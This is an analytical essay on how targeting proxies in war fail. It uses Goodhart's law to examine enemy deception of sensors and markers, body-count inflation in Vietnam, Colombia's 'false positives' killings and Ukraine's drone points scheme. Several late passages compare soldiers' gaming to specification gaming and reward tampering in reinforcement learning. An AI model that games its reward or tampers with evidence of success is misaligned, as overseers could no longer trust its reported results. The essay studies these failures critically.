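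Those omissions would have to be very large for the official ratios to be correct. The army's spokesman said in December 2023 that Israel had killed two civilians for every militant. With 53,000 dead, that ratio requires about 17,700 dead militants, or roughly one unlisted for every one on the list. Netanyahu's ratio of one to one requires 26,500, or about two unlisted for every one on the list. The 83 per cent figure is only an estimate, since it treats everyone not named as a civilian, and an opinion piece in The Forward called it "highly questionable". The total number of deaths is also uncertain, but the ministry's count is probably too low. DW reports that an independent survey found it to be a conservative minimum.

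In July 2025, the army told +972 and Local Call that its count was a complex process that drew on many sources, and did not dispute the figures. Three weeks later, when the Guardian asked about the same data, the army said that it wanted to "rephrase" its response. It then called the figures incorrect and said that they did not reflect the data in its systems, but did not explain what was wrong with them. The army has confirmed that the database exists.

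Later figures vary widely. In September 2025 The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* reported data from the conflict monitor Acled for the offensive that began that March. In July 2026 The Jerusalem Post's *IDF killed over 400 Hamas, Palestinian Islamic Jihad terrorists since October* reported that about 420 militants had been killed since the October 2025 ceasefire, at least half of all the Gazans killed in those nine months. Fighting under a ceasefire is more selective than an offensive, so some of the difference is probably real. How much of it is real depends on whether the army identified the 420 by name or inferred that they were militants from where they died.

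## How do enemies, informers and civilians respond once a proxy is known?

People outside a force can also change the link between a proxy and its goal. Someone who learns which signs the force looks for can stop showing them or make them appear on somebody else. This is adversarial misalignment. Unlike soldiers who inflate a count of the dead, these outsiders get no reward from the force. Manheim and Garrabrant relate it most closely to Campbell's law, the psychologist Donald Campbell's claim that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it.

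An opponent can work through any of the other three effects, so people inside the force may mistake his interference for one of them. Unlike those effects, though, an opponent will respond to whatever correction they make.

Hiding a marker and planting it on others have different effects. Suppose a district has 1,000 fighters, and the force lists everyone who shows a given marker, such as a type of phone or vehicle. At first 600 fighters and 200 civilians show it. Then the fighters learn that the force is using it.

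| What the fighters do | Fighters listed | Civilians listed | Fighters missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 600 | 200 | 400 | 75% |
| 480 of them drop the marker | 120 | 200 | 880 | 38% |
| They keep it and spread it to 400 more civilians | 600 | 600 | 400 | 50% |
| 480 of them pass it on to civilians | 120 | 680 | 880 | 15% |

Hiding the marker more than doubles the number of missed fighters and halves precision, even though no more civilians come under suspicion. Planting it triples the number of false targets but doesn't change the number of missed fighters. Passing it on increases both missed fighters and false targets while the list stays the same length, so a commander who watched only the length would not notice the change.

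### The sensors in Laos

From 1968 to 1972 the US Air Force tried to stop North Vietnamese trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the supply network that ran through southern Laos. Pilots often couldn't see the trucks under the trees, so aircraft dropped some 20,000 sensors along the roads in a programme called Igloo White. Microphones and vibration detectors sent signals through circling aircraft to a computer centre in Thailand, where analysts worked out where a convoy was heading (*Igloo White*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2004). The Air Force was using disturbances near the sensors as a proxy for trucks.

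Wind, thunder and frogs set off the American sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, and the North Vietnamese caused more false alarms by driving animals along it. Nalty (2005) suggests in *The War against Trucks*, the official Air Force history, that they may also have played recordings of truck engines. They destroyed some of the sensors they found and avoided others. A North Vietnamese general believed that his men could tell from the angle of an aircraft's dive whether it was dropping sensors or bombs.

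The Americans had few ways to catch a false signal. An Air Force general explained in 1971 that the sensors located a zone rather than a truck, so crews used weapons that covered an area. If the zone had no truck in it, the Americans might not have found out.

It is hard to say how much of the failure was due to deception. *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War* (Barrett-Taylor and Wilde, 2025) calls the project mildly successful at best and "easily spoofed". Nalty's history gives more weight to hiding. The sensors could monitor only roads that the Americans had already found, and the trail may have had as many as 12,000 miles of roads and paths, much of it under natural or man-made cover. When North Vietnam invaded the South in March 1972, it used tanks and guns that had come down the trail undetected. An Air Force intelligence officer told Congress that the sensors did report unusual traffic.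 But C. V. Sturdevant, who analysed the failure for the Air Force's Pacific headquarters, concluded that the sensors had covered only part of the network and that the mistake was to assume they covered all of it.

The Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 46,000 trucks in four dry seasons. The CIA and the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency discounted pilots' claims by 75 per cent. The Air Force historian Eduard Mark later defended the claims in part, finding that they roughly matched the number of trucks North Vietnam imported. His argument holds up for the first two seasons, when the Air Force claimed about 16,000 trucks and North Vietnam was importing somewhat fewer than 6,000 a year. It is harder to accept for the 20,000 claimed in 1970–71, unless mechanics repaired many damaged trucks and pilots hit them again.

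### Decoys in Kosovo

During NATO's 78-day air campaign against Yugoslavia in 1999, Serbian forces in Kosovo set out decoys for pilots who had to stay above 10,000 feet to avoid ground fire. Haun (2019), who flew 28 missions there as a pilot, describes the campaign in *Attacking Fielded Forces*. Near the end of the war, American commanders claimed to have destroyed half of the 300 Serbian tanks in the province. NATO soon cut the figure to 110, and in September 1999 to 93 tanks hit, 26 of them total losses. The Serbian commander admitted to losing 13.

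NATO's investigators reached their figure by examining 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. The Independent gave the breakdown:

| Finding | Reported strikes |
|---|---|
| Total loss confirmed on site | 26 |
| Hit supported by several sources | 67 |
| Same hit reported twice | 19 |
| Impossible to confirm | 60 |
| Decoy | 9 |

Newsweek obtained an earlier Air Force draft that listed 14 tanks verifiably destroyed, where the Pentagon had announced about 120 (Democracy Now!, *Serbian Historian Responds to Pentagon Report*). Dejevsky (2000), in *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed, says US air force*, reported that investigators had found evidence of 58 accurate strikes out of 744 "confirmed" ones. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks*, this was a working draft based on data from July 1999, and nobody had suppressed it. The counts also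 measure different things, because an army can tow away a damaged tank, so the wrecks found weeks later give only a minimum for the number of tanks hit.

Known decoys make up only 9 of the 88 reports that the investigators did not uphold, although the usual story is that decoys fooled NATO. Some of the 60 unconfirmed strikes may also have hit decoys, but double counting and missing evidence explain more of the gap than the nine confirmed decoys do.

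Haun also denies that pilots were naive for bombing decoys. From that height they often couldn't tell decoys from real targets, and a target that vanished when hit had probably been a fake. With few real targets and plenty of bombs, he argues, it was better to waste some than to let a tank escape. That is reasonable when hitting a false target only wastes a bomb on a dummy in a field. The argument is weaker when guided weapons are scarce, as Haun acknowledges, and it can't be applied to criteria for striking people.

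Serbian troops hurt NATO more by hiding their armour. They drove from village to village in confiscated civilian cars, which NATO's rules protected from attack, and went on expelling Kosovar Albanians. An armoured vehicle was still good evidence of a Serbian unit, but the units doing the most harm no longer needed armour.

### Phones that change hands

American forces in Afghanistan and elsewhere located some targets by their mobile phones or SIM cards. In February 2014 The Intercept quoted a former drone operator with the Joint Special Operations Command, who said some targets had as many as 16 SIM cards linked to their names. Some Taliban leaders put their cards in a bag at meetings, mixed them up and each left with a different one. Others, unaware that anyone was tracking them, lent their phones to friends, wives or children. The operator credited the method with removing terrorists and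 bomb-making networks, but said innocent people had "absolutely" died because of it.

Only the leaders were acting as adversaries. A man who lends his phone to his son without suspecting anything causes ordinary error, like the Hamas member in the account of Lavender. The two cases look identical to the drone crew, but lending probably happens at a steady rate that a force could estimate, whereas swapping will increase as more fighters learn why their commanders are dying. Some commanders hid instead. Vice's sources said these commanders changed SIM cards every eight hours, and a Taliban representative said the group passed messages by hand.

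Whether a swapped SIM card produces a false target depends on the goal. If the goal is to hit any Taliban fighter, two leaders who swap cards have not made the strike less precise. The legal scholars Chris Jenks and Geoffrey Corn take this view in *Eyes Wide Shut*, which puts the killing of the wrong Taliban leader "squarely in the 'not a problem' category". Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks disagree in Just Security's *Military Targeting Based on Cellphone Location*. They point out that the card may end up with a low-ranking fighter, and that the law weighs expected civilian deaths against military advantage. A strike that is lawful against a commander, even with several civilians nearby, may be unlawful against a foot soldier.

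No one has published a count of the civilians who died this way. The Intercept relied mainly on one anonymous operator, and Jenks and Corn point out that its named witness, the former drone crewman Brandon Bryant, had taken part in only seven strikes, all before February 2009. They also stress that the policy required two sources of intelligence. Goodman and Jinks note that the rate of civilian deaths from drone strikes in Pakistan fell as the use of phone tracking grew, possibly to zero in the latest year. President Obama tightened the rules for strikes in 2013, so phone tracking may not have caused the decline, but the trend is hard to reconcile with the idea that it was steadily increasing the harm to civilians.

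### Informers with rivals

The false informer fits Manheim and Garrabrant's formula, the agent's own goal multiplied by X, better than the hiding fighter does. X is the part of the proxy unrelated to the force's goal, which here means whatever makes an innocent man look like an insurgent, such as a rifle or a cousin in the Taliban. An informer who wants to harm a rival will name one who looks like an insurgent, because nobody will believe a tip about a harmless-looking rival, and naming a suspicious-looking stranger doesn't serve his goal.

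On 22 August 2008, American aircraft attacked the village of Azizabad in western Afghanistan. According to the news report *Afghan sentenced to death over killer US air strikes*, Afghan and UN investigators found that about 90 civilians had died, many of them children. The US military counted 33 civilians and 22 militants, so most of the dead were civilians even by its count. A court in Herat sentenced Mohammad Nader to death for giving the troops false information. StrategyPage (2009), a military news site, described the tip as a ploy to get his enemies killed. Blaming a lying informer is also convenient for the force that dropped the bombs, and his conviction doesn't establish what else went wrong.

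StrategyPage adds that a source who had been right several times might use his next tip to settle a score. His handlers treat his record as a proxy for honesty, but he controls that record. If he gives nine true tips about men he doesn't care about, his measured accuracy will be 100 per cent when he gives a tenth tip that he has a reason to lie about. Asking for a second source helps only if that source has no part in the feud.

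Powerful allies could do the same on a larger scale. The New York Times reported that many Afghans accuse General Raziq of Kandahar, a close American partner, of using US military power against his tribe's old rivals. Most of the American leaders it interviewed said they had seen him as the only partner who could beat back the Taliban there. An American official who had worked with him said, "We knew what we were doing, but we didn't think we had a choice". SIGAR (2026), the US government's watchdog for Afghan reconstruction, concluded in its final report that alliances with corrupt and abusive strongmen had bolstered the insurgency. The case of Haji Matin, a timber trader, shows how that could happen. A business rival's lie helped turn him into an insurgent leader. A force that judged the rival's tip by Matin's later career would have rated the rival a reliable informer.

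### Deceiving machine vision

Some missiles find their target in the last seconds of flight by comparing the view from a camera with a stored picture. In 2023, during the war in Ukraine, satellite photographs showed Russian bombers parked with everyday objects spread over their wings, and observers disagreed about why. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer vision models had difficulty recognising aircraft covered in this way. A person looking at the same photographs can still see a bomber. The covering can hide a real target from a model, so the resulting error would be a missed target. There is no public count of how many missiles it has diverted, if any.

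Laboratory tests measure the weakness more exactly. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson and colleagues used a standard set of small pictures on which the best programs make almost no mistakes. When an attacker could alter each picture slightly, their best program was right a then-record 74 per cent of the time. They estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90 per cent, because some alterations change what a picture shows. Progress has since been quick in places. In *Double Visual Defense* (2025), Wang and colleagues reported a model that resisted such alterations about 20 per cent better than the previous best on a much larger set of pictures.

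Neither figure applies directly to a battlefield. The laboratory attacker edits the image file itself and usually knows the program in detail, while a soldier has to change a real object and guess what the software looks for. But the soldier can learn from which vehicles the enemy hits and try again the next day. Haun recalls that in Kosovo the same tactics rarely worked for more than a few days.

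The mathematical theory of Goodhart's law has mostly left out opponents who manipulate a proxy on purpose. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) allows the error in a proxy to depend on the goal, whereas earlier work assumed the two were unrelated. In one of its examples, the largest errors tend to occur where the goal value is smallest, and the cases with the highest scores have almost none of what the user wanted. Fighters who plant a strong marker on civilians would create this pattern deliberately, but the paper does not model an opponent and leaves deliberate evasion to future work.

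### Who bears the cost?

As fighters drop a marker, civilians make up a growing share of the people who still show it. In the district above, 300 strikes on people picked at random from the original list would kill about 75 civilians. After 480 fighters have dropped the marker, the same number of strikes would kill about 190, even though the civilians have not changed their behavior. Keeping the criteria secret delays this, but survivors can learn something about the criteria from each strike.

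In May 1999 Haun bombed a barn in south-eastern Kosovo because he had seen freshly dug tank positions and heavy tracks leading to its door. Eleven years later the family told him that he had read the signs correctly, but the Serbian tanks had left the day before. The farming couple who owned the barn had then moved 60 sheep, a tractor and a car inside, and were in the house next door when the first bomb hit. Both survived. The tracks and tank positions were still there, but nobody had set out to deceive him.

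Civilians who learn the criteria can also change their behaviour to avoid meeting them. Law clinics at Stanford and New York University reported in *Living Under Drones* (2012) that some people in Pakistan's tribal areas avoided gathering in groups, including for the councils that settle disputes, for fear of attracting a strike. Civilians who do this give up part of their public life, but the proxy can become more precise as a result. If 100 of the 200 civilians in the example drop the marker and the fighters don't, precision rises from 75 to 86 per cent.

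Jenks and Corn argue that a militant who gives his phone to a civilian to escape attack is legally and morally culpable for that civilian's death. They consider this worse than giving the civilian a uniform, because someone wearing a uniform at least knows the risk. They say the American commander has done no wrong if he took reasonable precautions. US officials made a similar argument in Kosovo. DVIDS's *NATO, U.S. Claim Milosevic Uses Refugees as Human Shields* reported that they accused the Yugoslav president of using refugees to protect his forces.

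Additional Protocol I permits ruses such as camouflage and decoys, so a dummy tank is legitimate. It forbids using civilians as shields, and forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by pretending to be a civilian. Goodman and Jinks go further than Jenks and Corn on one point, arguing that deliberately handing out phones to civilians to evade attack could be a war crime. But under Article 51(8), one side's violations do not release the other from its duties to civilians, including the duty to take precautions, so an attacker must still do everything feasible to verify the target.

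In *A Rejoinder from Jenks and Corn re U.S. SIGINT Based Targeting*, Jenks and Corn answered that they had never meant to suggest that the law was indifferent to the use of faulty intelligence. They and Goodman and Jinks accept that an attack is judged by what was reasonable on the information available. The two pairs differ mainly over what an attacker must do once he knows that militants pass on their phones. A commander who has never heard of the practice may reasonably treat a phone as good evidence of who is holding it. Goodman and Jinks argue that once drone operators have reported the practice, the commander has to take it into account and will usually need other evidence of who is there before he fires.

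## How do soldiers and commanders game a count?

A force's own soldiers can distort a proxy as badly as the enemy can. If their careers depend on how many enemies they report killed, they have a reason to raise that number whether or not the enemy grows weaker. This is the cobra effect, which historians, judges and economists have documented more thoroughly than any other failure of targeting proxies.

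When a high command can't tell whether it is winning a campaign, it counts enemy dead and rewards the units that report the most. The soldiers in those units decide whom to shoot and then write the reports. Without the reward, they might hold fire on a man running across a field, but with it he adds to their total only if he dies. Soldiers who want the total to rise will accept weaker evidence that he is a fighter, both when they decide to fire and when they report the death.

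Soldiers and commanders can raise the total by fighting harder, as the command intends, or by inventing deaths. The worst way is to kill civilians and report them as enemy dead, which soldiers in Colombia did to thousands of people.

### Body counts in Vietnam

In earlier wars, staff officers could track progress by following the front line on a map. South Vietnam had no front line, and Washington had ruled out invading the North. General William Westmoreland, who commanded US forces from 1964 to 1968, chose attrition, which meant killing enemy soldiers faster than North Vietnam and the Viet Cong could replace them. Officers called the moment when losses overtook replacements the "crossover point", and they needed to count the dead to know whether they had reached it.

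The count also decided careers. Officers usually held a combat command for about six months, so they had little time to produce results their superiors would notice. *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives* (Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues, 2020) quotes earlier histories in which senior officers set "production quotas" of bodies and kept "debit" and "credit" scores for the units below them. Some soldiers with confirmed kills got three days at the beach, and others got medals, extra beer or light duty. One veteran said the rule of thumb in the bush was "If it's dead and Vietnamese, it's VC", which left soldiers with no test of whether a particular person was an enemy fighter.

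Operation Speedy Express is the best-known case. From December 1968 to May 1969, the US 9th Infantry Division, under Major General Julian Ewell, fought in the crowded Mekong Delta. It reported 10,899 enemy dead and 748 captured weapons, and lost fewer than 300 of its own soldiers. If all the dead were armed, the division recovered a weapon from about one in 15. If it had recovered a weapon from one in three, the 748 weapons would account for only about 2,250 armed dead.

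The division's report on the operation said that it killed many of the enemy at night or from helicopters, when troops could not search for weapons, and that many guerrillas carried none. Some of that is surely true, since guerrilla units include porters and scouts. But a helicopter crew that kills an unarmed man in a rice field at night would also find it very hard to tell whether he was a guerrilla or a farmer. In 1972 the journalist Kevin Buckley reported in Newsweek that a US official put the civilian dead at as many as 5,000. An internal army review, which the journalist Nick Turse described in The Nation in 2008, concluded that there was a fairly solid case for 5,000 to 7,000. If the division's count included all of those people, they made up roughly half of it or more.

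Ewell was known for demanding a high body count, and the army promoted him and gave him a larger command in 1969. In 1970 a sergeant from his former division wrote anonymously to Westmoreland that the pressure for bodies was leading soldiers to kill civilians in large numbers. The army looked into the letter but dropped the matter.

Many generals distrusted the numbers too. Douglas Kinnard, a retired general turned political scientist, sent a questionnaire to 173 army generals who had held commands in Vietnam, and about two-thirds replied. In *The War Managers* (1977) he reported that 61 per cent thought units often inflated the body count. Only 2 per cent called the kill ratio, which depended on the body count, a valid measure of progress, and 55 per cent called it misleading. They answered after the strategy had failed, when they had reason to distance themselves from it. Units could also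 inflate a count without killing farmers, so the survey is good evidence that the count misled commanders but weak evidence about who died.

In *No Sure Victory* (2011), the historian Gregory Daddis warns against focusing only on the body count, which he describes as one confused measure among many in Vietnam. In his account, headquarters collected far more data than it could use, including hectares cleared, roads open, defectors, weapons lost and a monthly security grade for each hamlet. The army never settled which of these measures showed progress in that kind of war, he writes. Larsen, in a thesis on performance measures in Vietnam and later wars, says politicians used them to show the media and the public that a war was going well, and commands used them to fend off political interference.

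Daddis's view fits the cobra effect better than it first seems to. Officers respond to whichever number their superiors reward, and in Vietnam that number varied between commands. The effect should therefore be strong in a division like Ewell's and weaker where a commander cared more about hamlets, so Speedy Express can't represent the whole American war.

### Colombia's "false positives"

Álvaro Uribe became president of Colombia in August 2002 and promised to defeat the country's left-wing guerrillas. Over the following years, soldiers lured young men with false job offers, killed them and reported them as enemies who had died in combat, dressing some in guerrilla uniforms. Colombians call these killings "false positives". The Special Jurisdiction for Peace, a court set up by a 2016 peace agreement, reported at least 6,402 of them between 2002 and 2008 (JEP, 2021).

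The court now gives a total of 7,837. *Colombia's JEP increases number of 'false positive' killings to 7,837* (Dorado Suaza, 2026) reports that the court extended the period to 1990–2016, drew on more records and expects the number to rise further. Uribe answered that the new figure includes years when he was not president (Panza, 2026, *Expresidente Uribe reaccionó a 7.837 falsos positivos y arremetió contra Iván Cepeda*). He is right, but that does not reduce the 6,402. In 2021 the court found that 78 per cent of all recorded victims died in those seven years.

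Most of the combat deaths that some units reported were unlawful killings. JEP (2025) describes a sample of 796 combat deaths that 19 units on the Caribbean coast reported from 2002 to 2008. Of these, 604 (76 per cent) were unlawful killings, and the victims included 26 children. In the southern department of Huila, JEP (2023) found that 192 of 264 reported combat deaths were murders.

The court found evidence of the pressure in the army's own files. A 2004 circular set a minimum number of kills and captures that a commander had to report to win a distinguished-service medal. From 2005, the service records of battalion-level commanders in one brigade contained kill targets. These were minimum numbers at first, and later required increases of 20 per cent and then 10 per cent on the previous year, whatever the unit's size or job. The officers who had led the brigade could not justify these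 targets to the court.

One battalion in the region, whose job was artillery and air defence, reported 28 combat deaths in under three years after a senior commander threatened to remove officers who brought no results. More than half of those deaths were murders. Anti-kidnapping squads had to compete in a ranking by kills, and their members earned leave, special lunches, bicycles, clothes and household appliances. One squad took at least 91 million pesos from a secret fund meant for informants and spent it on weapons, recruiters and other costs of the scheme.

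Commanders also discouraged captures, which would have been harder to fake than kills. JEP's *Subcaso Antioquia* (2023) describes a brigade under General Mario Montoya in 2002 and 2003 in which deaths in combat were the only indicator of success. Diario del Norte reports that members of the brigade testified that he demanded "barrels of blood" and rejected captures. The court charged Montoya over 130 killings and sent him to trial after he did not accept responsibility. By 2006 the defence ministry was taking steps to favour captures over kills, but brigade commanders on the coast went on demanding kills, and the number of victims there peaked in 2007.

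### Colonels, generals and courts

Acemoglu and colleagues asked whether the rewards drove the killings. They were all economists, and they started from a simple model of an army officer who can spend effort on fighting guerrillas or on producing false kills. His superiors reward him for

counted kills = real kills + α × false kills,

where α, between 0 and 1, is how easily he can pass a false kill off as real. Weak courts make α larger. In the simplest version, where fighting kills no civilians by accident and neither kind of effort makes the other harder, his effort on false kills is

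(size of the reward × how much he cares about it × α) ÷ cost of that effort.

Doubling the reward doubles his effort on both false kills and fighting. If better courts cut α from 0.8 to 0.2, his effort on false kills falls by three-quarters and his effort on fighting stays the same.

The model yields a test. If the extra civilian deaths were only a by-product of harder fighting, weak courts should be associated with more deaths among both guerrillas and civilians. If officers were killing civilians deliberately, weak courts should be associated with more civilian deaths alone.

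A secret army directive of November 2005 set prices for killing or capturing members of armed groups. It limited the number of payments for top leaders but not for ordinary fighters. A superior did not have to approve the operation in advance, and soldiers could justify a killing with intelligence they gathered afterwards. The money was meant for outside informants, but the directive did not exclude soldiers, and some received it. A presidential decree of May 2006 offered up to 12 months' salary for operations of "national importance", until Uribe revoked it a year later. Informal rewards, such as leave and promotion, had begun soon after he took office. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore treat 2003 to 2008 as the period of strong incentives.

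They then needed officers who cared about the reward to different degrees, and the army's growth made it possible to find them. The army expanded from about 160,000 soldiers to 430,000 within the decade and ran short of generals, so colonels took over brigades that generals would normally have led. Promotion from colonel to general is the hardest step in a Colombian officer's career, and a colonel commanding a brigade could hope that its results would earn him that promotion.

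The data cover 893 municipalities from 2000 to 2010. A Jesuit research centre supplied the record of civilian killings. The measure for the courts is the share of complaints against public officials in 1995–1999 that concerned judicial staff.

Before 2003, the average municipality had 0.010 false-positive incidents a year, in which the army killed civilians and counted them as rebels. The rate rose to 0.132 during the incentive period, about 13 times as high, and fell to 0.007 afterwards. Incidents in which the army killed real rebels rose only from 0.41 to 0.44 a year when the incentives began. Killings of civilians rose more where colonels led a larger share of the brigades and where courts were weaker. Killings of real rebels did not rise more where courts were weaker, as would be expected if the civilians were murdered deliberately.

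Acemoglu and colleagues used these results to estimate what would have happened under different officers or better courts:

| Hypothetical change | Civilians killed as "guerrillas" (1,181 recorded) | Rebels killed (8,373 recorded) |
|---|---|---|
| Generals lead every brigade | 72 fewer (−6%) | 165 fewer (−2%) |
| Every municipality has the best courts in the sample | 112 fewer (−9%) | 128 more (+2%) |

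These effects are small beside a thirteenfold rise. They measure only the differences between municipalities during the incentive period, not the effect of the rewards on the whole country. That effect was probably much larger, since killings jumped almost everywhere when the rewards came in. Killings fell again after 2008, although colonels by then led more brigades than ever. The end of the rewards may not fully explain the fall. In 2008 newspapers revealed that soldiers had abducted and murdered 22 men from Soacha, near Bogotá, and the army dismissed senior officers, so fear of exposure grew at the same time.

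The colonel result is also the weaker of the two. It shrinks by a third to a half when the authors allow each municipality its own trend, and colonels led almost no brigades in 2003 and 2004. The authors do not claim their estimates are causal. Their data contain fewer than a fifth as many victims as the court later counted, because the Jesuit centre recorded only cases with good evidence. If the missing cases cluster where courts were weakest, the true effect of the courts could be larger than the estimate in the table.

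The court's findings give some support to the idea that false kills helped officers' careers. Three of the five retired generals it charged in 2025 over killings on the coast had commanded a battalion or a cavalry unit of similar size at the time. Colonels lead battalions, so these three became generals later. The false kills plainly did not prevent their promotion, though this doesn't prove that the kills earned it.

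#### Did the rewards make Colombia safer?

Guerrilla attacks fell by about two-thirds between the years before 2003 and the incentive period, and Uribe's supporters credit his policy. Acemoglu and colleagues found that attacks by guerrillas and paramilitaries fell no more in municipalities with more colonels, where the incentives were strongest, and that the government attacked these groups less often there. They found no security gain from the extra pressure to report kills, though the policy as a whole may still have helped, because it also brought more soldiers and more money.

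In the same places, complaints against judicial staff rose as a share of all complaints. The paper's model predicts this, because an officer who gains from false kills also gains from courts that cannot investigate them. The paper presents this result cautiously because, in some versions of the analysis, the colonel-led areas already differed in 2002, before the rewards began.

Meanwhile, the count had stopped being informative. Official figures for 2002 to 2007 implied that more than 50,000 guerrillas had died, been captured or given up their weapons, but estimates of the guerrillas' strength around that time were close to 15,000.

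### Ukraine's points for drone units

Ukraine also openly rewards units for the enemies they kill. Under the Army of Drones Bonus programme, a unit submits video of a hit and receives "ePoints" if the hit is confirmed in DELTA, the army's battlefield software. It spends the points on drones, ground robots and electronic warfare equipment in an online shop, Brave1 Market. Andrii Hrytseniuk, the head of the government agency behind the programme, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), "The more you destroy, the more you receive." Digital State UA's *Ukraine's Brave1 Market* reports that the first brigade to order through the shop received its drones in six days.

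Ukraine's government sets the points and changes them as its priorities change. In August 2025 a tank was worth 8 points and a Russian drone pilot 25, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine turned combat into currency* lists about 6 points for killing a soldier and up to 50 for a mobile rocket launcher, and reports that units can also earn points for reconnaissance, logistics and evacuating the wounded. The scheme has since widened to snipers and short-range air defence. *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) reported that more than 400 units had joined and ordered equipment worth 33 billion hryvnias, roughly $750 million, in under a year.

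Officials argue that the scheme sends scarce drones to the crews who use them best. Before the scheme, many units had to raise money from the public. Units with few points still receive normal state supplies. But a crew in a quiet sector has less to shoot at and will earn less than an equally good crew under attack.

The reported distortions in Ukraine are mild compared with those in Colombia. In July 2025 a soldier told Paul Adams of the BBC that crews wasted time trying to claim one another's hits, or struck vehicles that were already disabled, to earn points. Hitting a burnt-out vehicle again wastes a drone and adds an error to the data. A more serious risk is that crews will strike soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, whom the law of war protects. A video can prove that a drone hit a man without showing whether he was still able to fight. Adams also reported that a prisoner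 taken alive earned far more points than a dead soldier, which gives crews a reason to take prisoners, unlike in Colombia, where some commanders turned away captures.

It is harder to tell how much the points have changed the fighting. Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister who runs the scheme, said in 2025 that raising the value of an infantryman from two points to six had doubled the number of enemies destroyed in a month, according to Euromaidan Press' *Politico*. Later that year, The Independent reported that units in the scheme had killed or wounded 18,000 Russians in September, twice as many as in the previous October. But the number of units taking part had just grown from 95 in August to 400, according to *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes 'viral'*. The additional units would raise the count by sending in more videos, even if nobody flew any better.

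### One number with two jobs

*Performance Measurement in Military Operations* (2015), by the political scientist Leo Blanken and the economist Jason Lepore, offers a way to compare these cases. It treats measurement in war as a principal-agent problem, in which one party relies on another whose actions he cannot fully observe. A commander uses a measure both to decide whether the campaign is working and to motivate his subordinates, who know that he will judge them by it. A measure that motivates them strongly may give him poor information, so he faces a trade-off.

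Suppose a unit kills 10 fighters in a bad month and 20 in a good one. If rewarded for a higher count, it fights harder and kills 12 and 24 instead. But it can also report false kills, and headquarters has signaled that it expects 30.

| Arrangement | Reported in a bad month | Reported in a good month |
|---|---|---|
| No reward | 10 | 20 |
| Reward, no outside checks | 30 (12 real) | 30 (24 real) |
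| Reward, checks that catch most false kills | 14 (12 real) | 26 (24 real) |

Without checks, the commander gets a fifth more real kills but can no longer tell a bad month from a good one. That leaves him worse off if he is deciding whether to change his strategy. The 24 false kills in the second row may be made up, or may include real people who were killed and wrongly counted as enemy fighters.

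In both Vietnam and Colombia, headquarters used a single number to judge the war and its officers, and relied on the units to report that number truthfully. The gaming went further in Colombia, partly because the rewards included money and officers had learned that the courts would not catch them. The victims were also easy to find. In both countries the enemy often wore no uniform, so a dead civilian with a rifle beside him looked much like a dead guerrilla.

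Ukraine is nearer to the third row. The reward is strong, but someone outside the unit sees the video. Most of the fighting is against uniformed soldiers along a front that most civilians have fled, so a crew has few chances to pass off a civilian as a Russian soldier. The prize is equipment, which benefits an officer less personally than a bonus or a holiday would, although a place at the top of the leaderboard may help his career.

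The scheme also partly separates motivating crews from gathering information. Points motivate the crews, while the ministry can learn from the confirmed hits, for example about which drones work best. But crews choose their targets with the points in mind, so when hits on infantry double after infantry become worth more points, an analyst can't tell from the total how much of the increase came from changes on the battlefield and how much from the extra points.

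What a kill count leaves out matters more when the count becomes a goal for the whole campaign. In January 2026, soon after becoming Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov set a goal of killing 50,000 Russian soldiers a month and said that video had confirmed 35,000 deaths the month before. This resembles Westmoreland's strategy of attrition in Vietnam, with much better evidence for each death. But video cannot show whether Russia will run out of recruits, and the Americans lacked the same information about their enemy in Vietnam.

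### People who game a specification

On paper, the Colombian army rewarded soldiers for killing guerrillas in combat, and murdering a civilian does not meet that criterion. The killings of civilians therefore count as specification gaming only if the specification is the one the army applied in practice. The people who handed out leave and medals did not see the combat. They saw a report, an operational order, and a body with a weapon, and soldiers learned to produce these. Forensic examiners later found one victim with his boots on the wrong feet and others with their fingers on the triggers of guns that had never been fired. In Krakovna and Kumar's terms, this is close to tampering, because the soldiers manipulated the evidence that led to the reward. A Ukrainian drone crew that hits an already disabled tank is a plainer example of specification gaming, because the crew did hit a real tank.

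*The lethality paradox* (Biggs, Hamilton and colleagues, 2025) describes a peacetime version, in which personnel game a lethality standard without developing the skill it is meant to measure. As with the boat that circled the same green blocks, these cases are largely the fault of what the designers chose to reward.

The method can also spread without anyone ordering it. The court found that none of the combat deaths one Colombian unit reported in 2006 were lawful. The unit nevertheless became a source of "successful" commanders, whom the army posted to new units to raise their numbers. Choosing officers by their counts favored whatever methods had produced those counts. Reinforcement learning similarly strengthens whatever behavior earns reward, but the program, unlike the officers, has no other knowledge of what its designers wanted.

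Soldiers knew about the murders, and some officers acted on what they knew. A colonel in one coastal brigade set kill quotas and wanted to top the army's ranking. General Jorge Arturo Salgado, who replaced him, investigated the reports and dismissed an officer who later confessed to 57 of the murders. The brigade's reported kills fell from 181 a year to 60.

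## What changes when a machine applies the criteria literally and at high volume?

The soldiers who inflated counts in Vietnam and Colombia did so because someone rewarded them, but a program that applies a fixed rule gets no reward and doesn't search for loopholes. If the rule is to flag every vehicle that stops at a certain address, the program flags the baker's van along with the fighter's car, even if nobody wanted a long list. This happens because the program applies the rule literally to a case that the people who wrote it did not think they had to mention.

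One way to tell literal application of the criteria from gaming is to ask what would happen if the command stopped caring how many targets it got. Gaming should fade, because it was a way of raising that number, but a machine applying the criteria literally would still list a baker's van that matched them.

Real systems mix the two. Software that ranks people by score and lists the top ones is selecting, so it is subject to regressional error. Literal application causes three further problems, even when the threshold stays the same and nobody cheats.

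### The judgment nobody wrote down

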